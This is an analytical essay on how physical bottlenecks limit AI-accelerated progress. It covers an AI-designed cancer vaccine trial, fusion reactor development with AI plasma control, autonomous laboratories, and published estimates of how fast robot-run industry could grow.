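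In a phase 2 trial with 157 melanoma patients, the combination cut the risk of recurrence or death by 44% compared with Keytruda alone. The companies began a phase 3 trial in 2023. By September 2026 they had announced that the trial met its goals: patients lived longer before the cancer returned or spread to distant parts of the body. Both measures are surrogates for overall survival, which will take longer to measure. Primack and Rychlewski call the treatment perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but add that the AI makes decisions about individual patients rather than developing a drug from scratch.

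Every patient gets a different vaccine, so nobody could run a separate phase 3 trial for each design. Instead, the trial tests the method of designing and making the vaccines. If regulators approve that method, an algorithm's new designs can reach patients in weeks, without a new trial. But the first test of the method took about three years in phase 3 alone, and regulators would have to decide how much the algorithm could change before the companies needed to test it again.

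## Fusion reactors

Most fusion researchers share about ten leading machines, according to Griffin, Wallace and Brown's *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay based on interviews with 25 experts. Drug companies, by contrast, can test hundreds of candidates in patients at once. Replacing a fusion machine that falls short can take ten years or more, so the date of the first fusion power station depends heavily on how many machines engineers must build before one works well enough. Data centres can get electricity from other sources, so a long wait for fusion would do little to slow AI self-improvement.

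### What a fusion power station has to do

Most designs would fuse two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron, and the neutron carries four fifths of the energy, as Abreu and Pitts (2026) show in *Status of ITER*. The fuel must be a plasma (a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms) at more than 100 million degrees. A tokamak, the most common type of machine, holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. The field also traps the helium, which helps keep the plasma hot. The neutrons have no electric charge, so they escape the field and heat the walls. A power station would turn that heat into electricity.

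Physicists measure progress by Q, the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma. ITER, an experimental tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. But it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run and won't generate any electricity itself, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). So far only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, has achieved a Q above 1.

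Researchers need a working machine, or something close to one, to solve three problems. The first is how a plasma behaves when it mostly heats itself. At a Q of 10, the helium produced by fusion in ITER would supply 100 megawatts of heating, twice as much as the machine's own heaters. In past tokamaks, most of the heat came from external heaters, which operators could adjust. Physicists can simulate a self-heating plasma, but the most detailed simulations take weeks on a supercomputer and still rely on approximations.

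The second problem is the heat on the reactor's walls. Pietro Barabaschi, who heads ITER, writes in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (2025) that the parts of the reactor that take the plasma's exhaust must withstand 10 to 20 megawatts per square metre. He doesn't think anyone has yet shown a robust way for a power station to handle such heat.

Neutrons also damage a reactor's walls over the years. ITER aims for a lifetime dose of at least 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre. A power station wall receiving one megawatt of neutrons per square metre would reach that dose in less than four months, so even ITER can't test what five years of that exposure would do to a wall.

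The third problem is fuel. A power station producing a gigawatt of fusion power all year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium, which is scarce. The station would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a "blanket" containing lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material such as lead that releases extra neutrons. If the blanket replaced only 95% of the tritium, the operator would have to buy nearly 3 kilograms a year.

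Barabaschi reports that no existing blanket design breeds enough tritium while also fitting in ITER's dimensions and withstanding its full range of conditions. In November 2026 the British project STEP was still looking for a company to develop its blanket, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026).

### What AI has contributed

AI has made the most visible progress in controlling plasmas. A tokamak's control system has to adjust the magnets within milliseconds to stop the plasma from touching the wall. In reinforcement learning, a controller practises on a simulated machine and gets a reward for keeping the plasma close to its target. Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists showed in 2022 that such a controller could shape plasmas in a real tokamak. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues,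 2026) lists five machines on which learned controllers have since adjusted the magnets.

Adishchev and colleagues studied the start of a run, when operators raise the current and form the plasma into its final shape. Engineers usually propose a plan, retune the controller, simulate the result and start again. The team instead trained one controller to handle many plans and tried it on 1,024 simulated runs of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. It formed the right type of plasma in 86% of them and held it to the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. Most failures came at the highest currents, which may be impossible to reach without extra heating. A controller like this could save engineers a lot of preparation, but nobody has yet shown that this one works on the real machine.

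Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for a machine the size of ITER. The controller adjusts the current, the heating and the plasma's height together to control how much heat the plasma holds and how tightly its magnetic field twists. It trained on up to 4,000 simulated runs of 200 seconds each. ITER's operators hope eventually to start a run every half hour, and at that rate 4,000 runs would take 83 days without a break.

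The controller also still worked when the physicists gave it a false reading or changed the physics in the simulation without retraining it. This suggests it doesn't depend on one set of equations being exactly right. But the alternative equations were also approximations, and a real self-heating plasma could behave differently from all of them.

Other uses of AI save time at a computer. Researchers can run a slow simulation many times, train an AI model on the results, and then use the model to get similar answers much faster. Griffin and colleagues describe models of this kind for plasmas and for the strength of wall materials. AI can also predict disruptions, the sudden losses of plasma that can damage a machine, in data from past experiments. Predicting them early enough to stop them on a more powerful machine remains an open problem.

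Part of the difficulty is a lack of usable data. JET, a tokamak near Oxford, ran for 40 years until 2023, but most of its data are raw and unchecked, and much of what its scientists learned is in logbooks. Releasing the data may need agreement from all of JET's European partners. Griffin and colleagues want at least 30% of it published by 2028. Because the measurements already exist, the obstacles are the labour of preparing them and permission to release them.

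Kelly argued that past nuclear experiments don't contain enough information to design a working reactor. Nobody has properly tested this claim, because AI systems haven't had access to most of the records. Still, the records can't include data on years of neutron damage, because no machine has produced it. They also cover a narrow range of conditions, because experiments are expensive and scientists prefer ones they expect to succeed.

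### The construction of ITER and SPARC

Construction of ITER began in 2010, and the first plasma was due in 2018. In 2016 the project moved that date to 2025. Under a new plan announced in 2024, ITER should start operating in 2034, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. It should first use tritium in 2039 and reach a Q of 10 in 2044. Under the earlier plan, ITER would have started in 2025 with fewer systems in place, so the nine-year difference slightly overstates the delay.

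Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that crews finished lowering the seventh of the ITER tokamak's nine large sections into place on 26 November 2026, putting the project about six months ahead of its new schedule.

The table gives an example from ITER of each of the five kinds of delay.

| Cause | What happened at ITER | What helped or could help |
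|---|---|---|
| Labour | Crews took 18 months to assemble the first section | With practice and better processes, they later took 6.5 |
| Equipment | The magnets needed hundreds of tonnes of a superconductor, but the world made 15 tonnes a year | New production lines raised output to 100 tonnes a year |
| Waiting time | A magnet takes two weeks to cool for a test and two more to warm up | Testing several magnets at once |
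| Missing information | Cooling pipes corroded, cracked and leaked, so crews had to replace them | Testing the materials and welds earlier |
| Permission | The French regulator halted assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding | Agreeing on the safety case in stages |

Making all the magnets took about 17 years. The problems were partly political, because the members divided the work among themselves, and Barabaschi blames the complicated partnership for some of the extra cost. ITER (2026) announced in June that the regulator had exempted the plasma chamber from European pressure-equipment rules, which should save time and money.

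Construction of SPARC, the private machine mentioned earlier, has gone faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems started building it in 2021 and once projected a first plasma in 2026, according to *SPARC (tokamak)*. By January 2026 the company expected it in 2027, Fortune (2026) reported. In July the company's chief executive said SPARC was roughly 80% complete and would be finished in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises 1 billion*.

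SPARC can be much smaller than ITER mainly because its new magnets use a superconductor that allows a stronger field, which can hold a hot plasma in less space. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, reports that CFS tested large prototypes in 2021 and 2024 and had tested 13 of the main magnets by August 2026. SPARC's designers are aiming for a Q above 10, so it could produce a self-heating plasma well before ITER. But its pulses will last only ten seconds and it won't breed its own tritium, so researchers will learn little from it about how walls wear out or whether a blanket works.

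Commonwealth Fusion Systems is preparing its first power station, ARC, in Virginia before it has SPARC's results. It has published the physics behind the design (Proctor, 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*), and in September it announced a large order of superconducting tape (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The company hopes to start the 400-megawatt plant in the early 2030s (Nuclear News, 2026, *From SPARC to ARC*). Moderna took the same kind of risk when it overlapped its vaccine trials.

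### A worked estimate for the first power station

Epoch AI proposed in July 2026 that researchers estimate how long particular technologies would take to develop with advanced AI. Its procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, for example how many copies run, how fast they think and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate the time or resources they would need.

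Epoch AI argues that forecasts of economic growth don't show when any specific invention will arrive. The only public estimate it knows of that follows its procedure is Damon Binder's calculation that solar power built with abundant robot labour could double within weeks.

Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent by arguing that an estimate for AI systems as good as human experts is still useful. If those systems could build something within a few years, it argues, smarter systems could too. As an example of a successful prediction, it cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed only that spaceflight was possible, not when it would happen.

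For fusion, the first step could define the technology as a plant that supplies electricity to the grid for a year, runs at least 70% of the time and breeds all its tritium. Barabaschi thinks fusion plants must run 70–80% of the time to compete. The second step could assume that, from January 2027, millions of AI systems match the best human experts at all computer work and can direct people, but have no capable robots.

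The third step needs a time for each stage. The figures below are rough and meant only to illustrate the method.

| Stage for each machine | Low case (years) | High case (years) | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 0.5 | AI does nearly all of it |
| Permission | 0.5 | 2 | Rules differ between countries |
| Building | 3 | 6 | SPARC is taking about six years; AI direction might halve that |
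| Commissioning | 0.5 | 1.5 | ITER allows 18 months, including a reserve |
| Running and experiments | 1 | 5 | ITER allows five years from first using tritium to a Q of 10 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | |

In the low case, SPARC works and the next machine is the power station, so the estimate is five years, or the start of 2032. In the high case, engineers need three more machines, built one after another: one for the plasma, one for the walls and blanket, and then the power station. That takes 45 years, until 2072.

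The next table changes one assumption at a time, giving the low case the high case's value and the high case the low case's.

| Assumption changed | Low case becomes (years) | High case becomes (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 45 |
| Number of machines | 15 | 15 |
| Running and experiments | 9 | 33 |
| Building | 8 | 36 |
| Permission | 6.5 | 40.5 |
| Commissioning | 6 | 42 |
| Design | 5.5 | 43.5 |

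The number of successive machines affects the total time most, because each extra machine repeats every other delay. Faster design has a much smaller effect. Commonwealth Fusion Systems started construction about three years after its founding in 2018, and spent part of that time developing magnets. If people needed three years to design each machine, the high case would take 52.5 years, compared with 45 years with AI design, a speedup of less than 1.2 times.

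Existing plans fall within this range. The low case is close to the company's target for ARC, which assumes no such AI, though ARC has a head start on design and permits. STEP should start operating in the early 2040s. *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that China aims for commercial use by 2050. The need for permission could rule out the low case in some places. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants its rules and financing for commercial plants ready by 2034.

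Past experience also suggests that five years per machine is optimistic. The American tokamak Alcator C-Mod made its record run in September 2016. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) describes it as a forerunner of SPARC. SPARC should follow about 11 years after that run, though the company building it also had to develop new magnets in that time.

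Building several machines at once could reduce the number that must be built one after another. If each blanket design had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three machines with different blankets would work would be 78%. It would be lower if all three shared a fault, such as the same weak wall material. Testing parts separately is cheaper, and it worked for SPARC's magnets. Barabaschi suggests building small fusion devices mainly to produce neutrons, so that engineers could test walls and blankets in them while others study the plasma elsewhere.

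### What an AI's design could change

People can carry out an AI system's designs for fusion reactors, because they already build these machines. The company building SPARC has more than 1,000 staff. At ITER, more than 100 people worked in shifts for about 24 hours to install the section added in November, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. So an AI system wouldn't gain much just by hiring people, and would have to help them build faster or give them a better design.

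AI could probably speed up reactor assembly both by giving crews better instructions and by catching mistakes. ITER's crews became nearly three times as fast at assembling a section, mostly by learning from experience. Good instructions might have given them part of that speed from the start. Catching mistakes could save even more time. ITER's crews installed their first section in May 2022 and had to remove it for repairs 14 months later, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track*. They reinstalled it in 2025.

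An AI system could also look for a reactor that is easier to build. Barabaschi recommends involving manufacturers early, avoiding needlessly strict specifications and leaving enough room for assembly and repairs. He warns that a smaller machine isn't always cheaper, because it concentrates heat on a smaller area of wall and its parts are so tightly packed that changing one can force changes to others. AI could compare thousands of these trade-offs, though it would need accurate data from factories about which parts were hard to make.

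The biggest gain would come from a reactor that engineers could change without replacing it. Operators can install new control software in a day. If robots could also swap the blanket and walls, a bad blanket would require new parts instead of a new reactor. Suppose that in the high case, two of the three rounds needed only new parts, and each of those rounds took two years to make and install the parts and five years to run experiments. The total would fall from 45 years to 29. AI could work on designing such a reactor now, but crews would have to swap the parts by remote control, because nobody can enter a fusion reactor once neutrons have made it radioactive.

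## Robot laboratories and automated factories

People do most physical work, except in places as dangerous as a fusion reactor, because machines can't yet do it as well or as cheaply. If machines could, AI systems might run the whole loop of design, building and testing, and companies could build robots instead of recruiting and training workers. Laboratories have already automated parts of this loop, but factories that build more factories without human help exist only in calculations.

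### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of them. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a detailed test of one in February 2026. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo ran them in its cloud laboratory in Boston, a robotic laboratory that customers use over the internet.

The researchers wanted to make a protein more cheaply. In cell-free protein synthesis, biologists break cells open and mix the contents with DNA and other chemicals to make the protein. The ingredients affect one another, so even an expert can't easily find the best recipe without testing many. The researchers chose a protein that glows green so that an instrument could measure how much of it each mixture made.

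Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. GPT-5 designs a plate with 384 tiny wells. It chooses 78 mixtures and repeats each one four times, and most of the other wells hold controls.
2. Software checks that the ingredients are in stock, that the volumes fit and that the controls are in place. Some designs fail, so GPT-5 produces twice as many as the laboratory needs.
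3. Robots fill the wells. Each robotic cart carries one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser or an incubator, and arms and a track pass the plates from cart to cart.
4. The mixtures incubate, usually for 20 hours, and an instrument measures the glow.
5. GPT-5 receives the results, writes a notebook entry about them and designs the next round.

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 overfilled the wells. In the other, it converted units incorrectly, so the wells contained nothing but two sugars and made no protein.

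| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started without any data |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, data tools, a rival team's paper, better cell extract and DNA |
| 5 | 62 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | Designs scored against criteria that experts had written |

The six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures in six months, and the last three rounds took two of those months. The whole project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates.

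### How much of the saving came from GPT-5

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram of the best earlier recipe, which another team had published in August 2025. A litre of the new mixture cost about 23% less than a litre of the old one and produced 27% more protein.

Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, which had made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost. GPT-5 didn't choose those amounts, because the laboratory's standard set-up put the same amount of extract and DNA into every well. But it did find combinations of the other ingredients that gave a high yield despite the smaller amounts. Ginkgo's staff also improved the extract and the DNA before round 4, when the results got much better. GPT-5 got access to the internet and the rival team's paper in the same round, so nobody can tell how much each change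 contributed.

The comparison has another weakness. The $698 figure came from the other team's paper, and both teams measured their yields in small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the robots' plates. Ginkgo's staff ran the tubes by hand. Of the six leading recipes, the cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the plates. A quick robotic test used in place of a slower one can therefore rank the candidates wrongly, as a surrogate measure can in a cancer trial.

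OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system. When the researchers tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard method.

### The work that people still did

Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also solved problems that GPT-5 could only point out. Early on, identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40%. After GPT-5 noted this in its notebook, the staff tested different solutions by hand until the robots could dispense them accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and people had to find suppliers for them, but nobody sold most of the enzymes it suggested.

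Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, but the project took six months. Even the last three rounds took about 20 days each. Some of that time was spent running the plates in batches and improving the process between rounds. Incubation therefore wasn't the main limit, and a better-organised laboratory with more machines could have finished much sooner.

The robots improved throughput far more than latency. They tested thousands of mixtures per round, but each round took weeks. Red Queen Bio's scientists had tested about ten variants by hand in a day or two.

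### Berkeley's A-Lab

A-Lab's robots mix powdered ingredients, bake them, and scan the products with X-rays to identify the result. The laboratory now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American.

People still have to step in when something in the laboratory jams or spills. The robots can't always restart themselves, so the laboratory alerts a graduate student, who can look through its cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. This lets one person look after a laboratory that runs all night, but a fault that someone has to fix in person may stop it until morning.

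The laboratory has had more serious trouble interpreting its results. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the robots' speed did not help settle the dispute. The journal later published a correction.

Ginkgo's results were easier to interpret than A-Lab's, because a brighter glow meant more protein. A-Lab has to work out which crystals produced an X-ray pattern. Mistakes can accumulate when each experiment builds on the last. If a laboratory interpreted nine out of ten results correctly, it would have a 59% chance of getting five in a row right.

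### Later progress in 2026

Connecting instruments from different makers usually takes specialists weeks or months, because each instrument has its own programming interface. In August 2026 Anthropic offered a common interface that reduces this work to hours or minutes, according to its *Model Hardware Standard research preview*. Software for each device gives an AI agent simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. It also provides safety limits and information the code may not include, such as the weight of a robot arm.

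Early users of the standard reported good results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one kind of drug-dose experiment about three times as fast as before. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an AI agent wrote a controller that returns a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. But when protein samples foamed at the drug company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to see that the errors had a physical cause and weren't software bugs. The standard also doesn't work with devices that have no programming interface.

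Anthropic has its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Deutscher's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026) reported in September that the company planned to automate some of the lab's tasks with robots controlled by Claude. For now, the company says, "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months*, 2026).

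On 23 September Anthropic announced the laboratory's first discovery, a group of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database and found the enzymes' genes beside a repeating pattern that resembles CRISPR. A biologist in Copenhagen objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Hunt (2026) covered the dispute in October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic's experts don't yet know what the enzymes do, according to Bassi (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*. The agents could search existing data quickly, but finding out what the enzymes do will take experiments.

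*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well AI agents make the decisions that an autonomous laboratory needs. It gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects, asked what to do next, and graded their answers against criteria based on what each laboratory had actually decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An agent that proposed a better experiment than the laboratory's own could have lost marks for it.

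In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data. Real data include failed experiments and unclear images, which tests based on published figures may leave out. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fell short in some areas.

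Choosing better molecules to test can save more work than using faster robots. Deutscher reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed 12 molecules to attach to a protein, and half of them were hits, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. At those rates, a laboratory would need to make and test about two molecules per hit instead of seven to ten.

Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries depend on intelligence rather than on the number of experiments. His company would benefit if that were true, but the LabBench results also suggest that robots alone won't be enough.

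### Robots that build robots

A robotic laboratory still depends on people to build its robots. In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar imagine a stage after AI-directed human labour in which robots do that work too. Some factories would make parts for machines, which would make parts for other machines, until together they could make everything the factories contained, without any single robot needing to copy itself.

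Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI systems to control the robots.

The first method is to estimate how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment. American manufacturers own about $2 of buildings and machines for every $1 of value they add in a year. If all the value they added took the form of new buildings and machines, they could double their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think skilled AI management could make this two to four times as fast, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

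The second method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise the cost and lengthen the payback time to one or two years. Removing the cost of human planning and management might then halve that time, which again gives about a year.

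The two answers are similar, but both depend on large adjustments that Davidson and Hadshar chose by judgement. In one part of their analysis, they give only a rougher figure, "on the order of a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was high, so an estimate of one to two years seems possible, though fast.

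Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double more quickly over time, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they produce more. They think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the following three would take three months each. After these nine doublings, there would be about 500 times as many robots in a little over five years.

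The proposed final stage relies on very small machines, because small things can reproduce faster. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so small, complex things can copy themselves quickly. But nobody has designed tiny machines that can build a turbine or a chip factory, and the animals' growth rates don't show that engineers could.

### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder started from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder asked how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI replaced every worker but every industry kept its 2017 methods.

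In simplified form, the calculation rests on one equation:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. K is the equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. A computer finds the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible.

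Suppose an economy has only one industry, which makes $100 of machinery a year. Production uses up $40 of that and replacing worn-out machines takes another $10, which leaves $50. If it takes $80 of machines to produce $100 a year and the whole $50 goes into new machines, the economy grows at a rate of 50/80, or about 0.63 a year, and doubles in 1.1 years. If people consume $40 of the $50, the rate falls to about 0.13 and doubling takes about five and a half years.

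Today people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces old equipment. Binder explains that building many more factories would make little sense now because there would be nobody to work in them. Robots would remove that limit, so an automated economy could put far more of its output into growth.

Binder gives the details in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, which uses a slightly coarser list of 398 industries. The table shows the results for plants that run day and night, with breaks for maintenance. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

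| Added assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and computing has a price too | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Equipment is delayed by a month, buildings by six months | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

If plants kept to today's working hours, the doubling time in the fourth row would be about 1.5 years. The price of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. With today's hours and without the construction delays, it rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots and computing are ten times as expensive.

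These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output now but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* therefore calculates how long the change would take if consumption stayed at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months. Energy, which Binder uses as a rough measure of the whole economy, takes about four years to double and then about two to double again. Energy grows slowly at first because power stations need a lot of equipment and the energy industry is already large.

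### Testing the estimates

Keeping 2017 methods makes the estimate cautious in one way, because those methods were designed around human workers. Automated companies would need no offices, and they could use simpler machines that need more labour. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder allows for such changes and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Some of these changes are speculative: in one version of the calculation, industries return to methods from as early as 1947, when factories used less machinery and more workers.

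But even a breakdown into 402 industries averages over many products, which can hide a shortage of one essential machine. If the United States produced twice as much machinery overall, it would still have to wait for ASML to make more of its chip-printing machines, or learn to make its own.

Long construction times slow the calculated growth by less than their full length, because some of a building's cost is paid near the end of construction, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half the construction time. If every building took four years, longer than TSMC's Arizona factory took, and equipment took about three months to become useful, output would still double in about a year and a half.

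Delays matter more as everything else gets faster. Part 3 gives a formula for an economy with a single industry:

$$g = ae^{-gT}$$

Here a is the growth rate if new equipment is useful immediately, and T is the delay in years. If a is 1 and T is one year, g is 0.57. Making the equipment ten times as productive raises a to 10 but g only to 1.75, so growth becomes about three times as fast. As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't speed up, in this case the delay, takes a growing share of the time.

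The calculation depends most on the assumption that AI can do all human cognitive work. In August 2026 Binder wrote that current systems were not close to this, though some forecasters now think it could happen before 2028. Binder argues that such an AI could also control robots. People have handled radioactive material and performed surgery by remote control for decades, so the machines are good enough for some skilled work with a competent operator.

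That is good evidence about the jobs people already do remotely but weaker evidence about other jobs, because people chose the remote ones partly for their suitability. The robot in OpenAI's cloning experiment, for example, did much worse than people at handling cells.

Binder replies that a few manual tasks wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could help with it, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This works if most people can learn the remaining tasks. If only trained specialists could install chip-making machines, and they already spent half their working time on it, they could install only twice as many by doing it full-time.

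Growth could take longer than Binder estimates, because Part 3 assumes that AI eliminates the time needed for regulatory approval. The four-year doubling of energy production would require much faster approvals than in the United States today, where a typical power project takes about five years.

Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because any country that allowed robots would become much richer than its rivals. This is a good reason to expect some country to allow them, but weaker evidence of how fast that country could grow, especially if it needed to import machines that other governments refused to sell.

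The first robot factories could also take longer than Binder's model allows. Davidson and Hadshar wrote in May 2025 that companies had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Binder's model passes 20 million about four years after full automation, which would take nearly eight doublings, or about one every six months. It reaches that number by quickly moving existing industry into robot production, and Binder acknowledges that it assumes a mature automated economy from the start. Companies might reduce the delay by building robots before AI can do every job.

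Critics have also questioned whether models like this can predict anything so unlike past experience. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gave about even odds that this century would see widespread automation followed by explosive growth, which it defined as world output rising at least 30% in a year. That is much slower than doubling every year. Binder replies that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen. They may be right, but then the disagreement is mainly about what AI and robots will be able to do.

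### The limits that robots leave

| Limit | What robots could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Factories could produce more workers | Skills that robots lack, and unusual faults |
| Equipment | Factories could make more of it | A slow start with the machines that exist now |
| Waiting time | Robots could start each step promptly | Concrete setting, cells growing, diseases progressing |
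| Missing information | Laboratories could run many more tests | Facts that only a long test can reveal |
| Permission | Robots could keep better records for inspectors | Decisions about sites, trials and the robots themselves |

A robot running all 168 hours of the week works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour job. If the robot worked at the same speed as the person and design were instant, the ten-month loop would shrink to about five months, four of which would be spent waiting.

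Binder's own list of delays that automation can't remove includes the time it takes for concrete to harden, living things to grow, and new chip factories to reduce their rate of faulty chips. Robots could pour a foundation at night, but the concrete would still need time to set. If the economy became large enough, they could also build a thousand test reactors at once, but that wouldn't shorten a five-year test of a reactor wall.

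### Automated factories and the supply of AI chips

Automated factories could speed up AI self-improvement through the hardware loop. But the number of AI chips already roughly doubles each year, about as fast as the whole automated economy Binder describes would grow. Robots might therefore do more to sustain the growth in chips than to speed it up.

Without robot laboratories and automated factories, AI self-improvement can't last for long. If AI data centres used 1% of the economy's output and doubled every year while the rest of the economy stood still, they would need all of its output in less than seven years. Shortages of electricity and skilled workers would stop their growth well before that. If the whole economy doubled every year, data centres could keep doubling and still use only 1% of its output.

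The extra electricity would arrive slowly at first. In Binder's model, energy production takes about four years after full automation to double. By then, the accelerating software loop described earlier would already have produced its thousandfold improvement.
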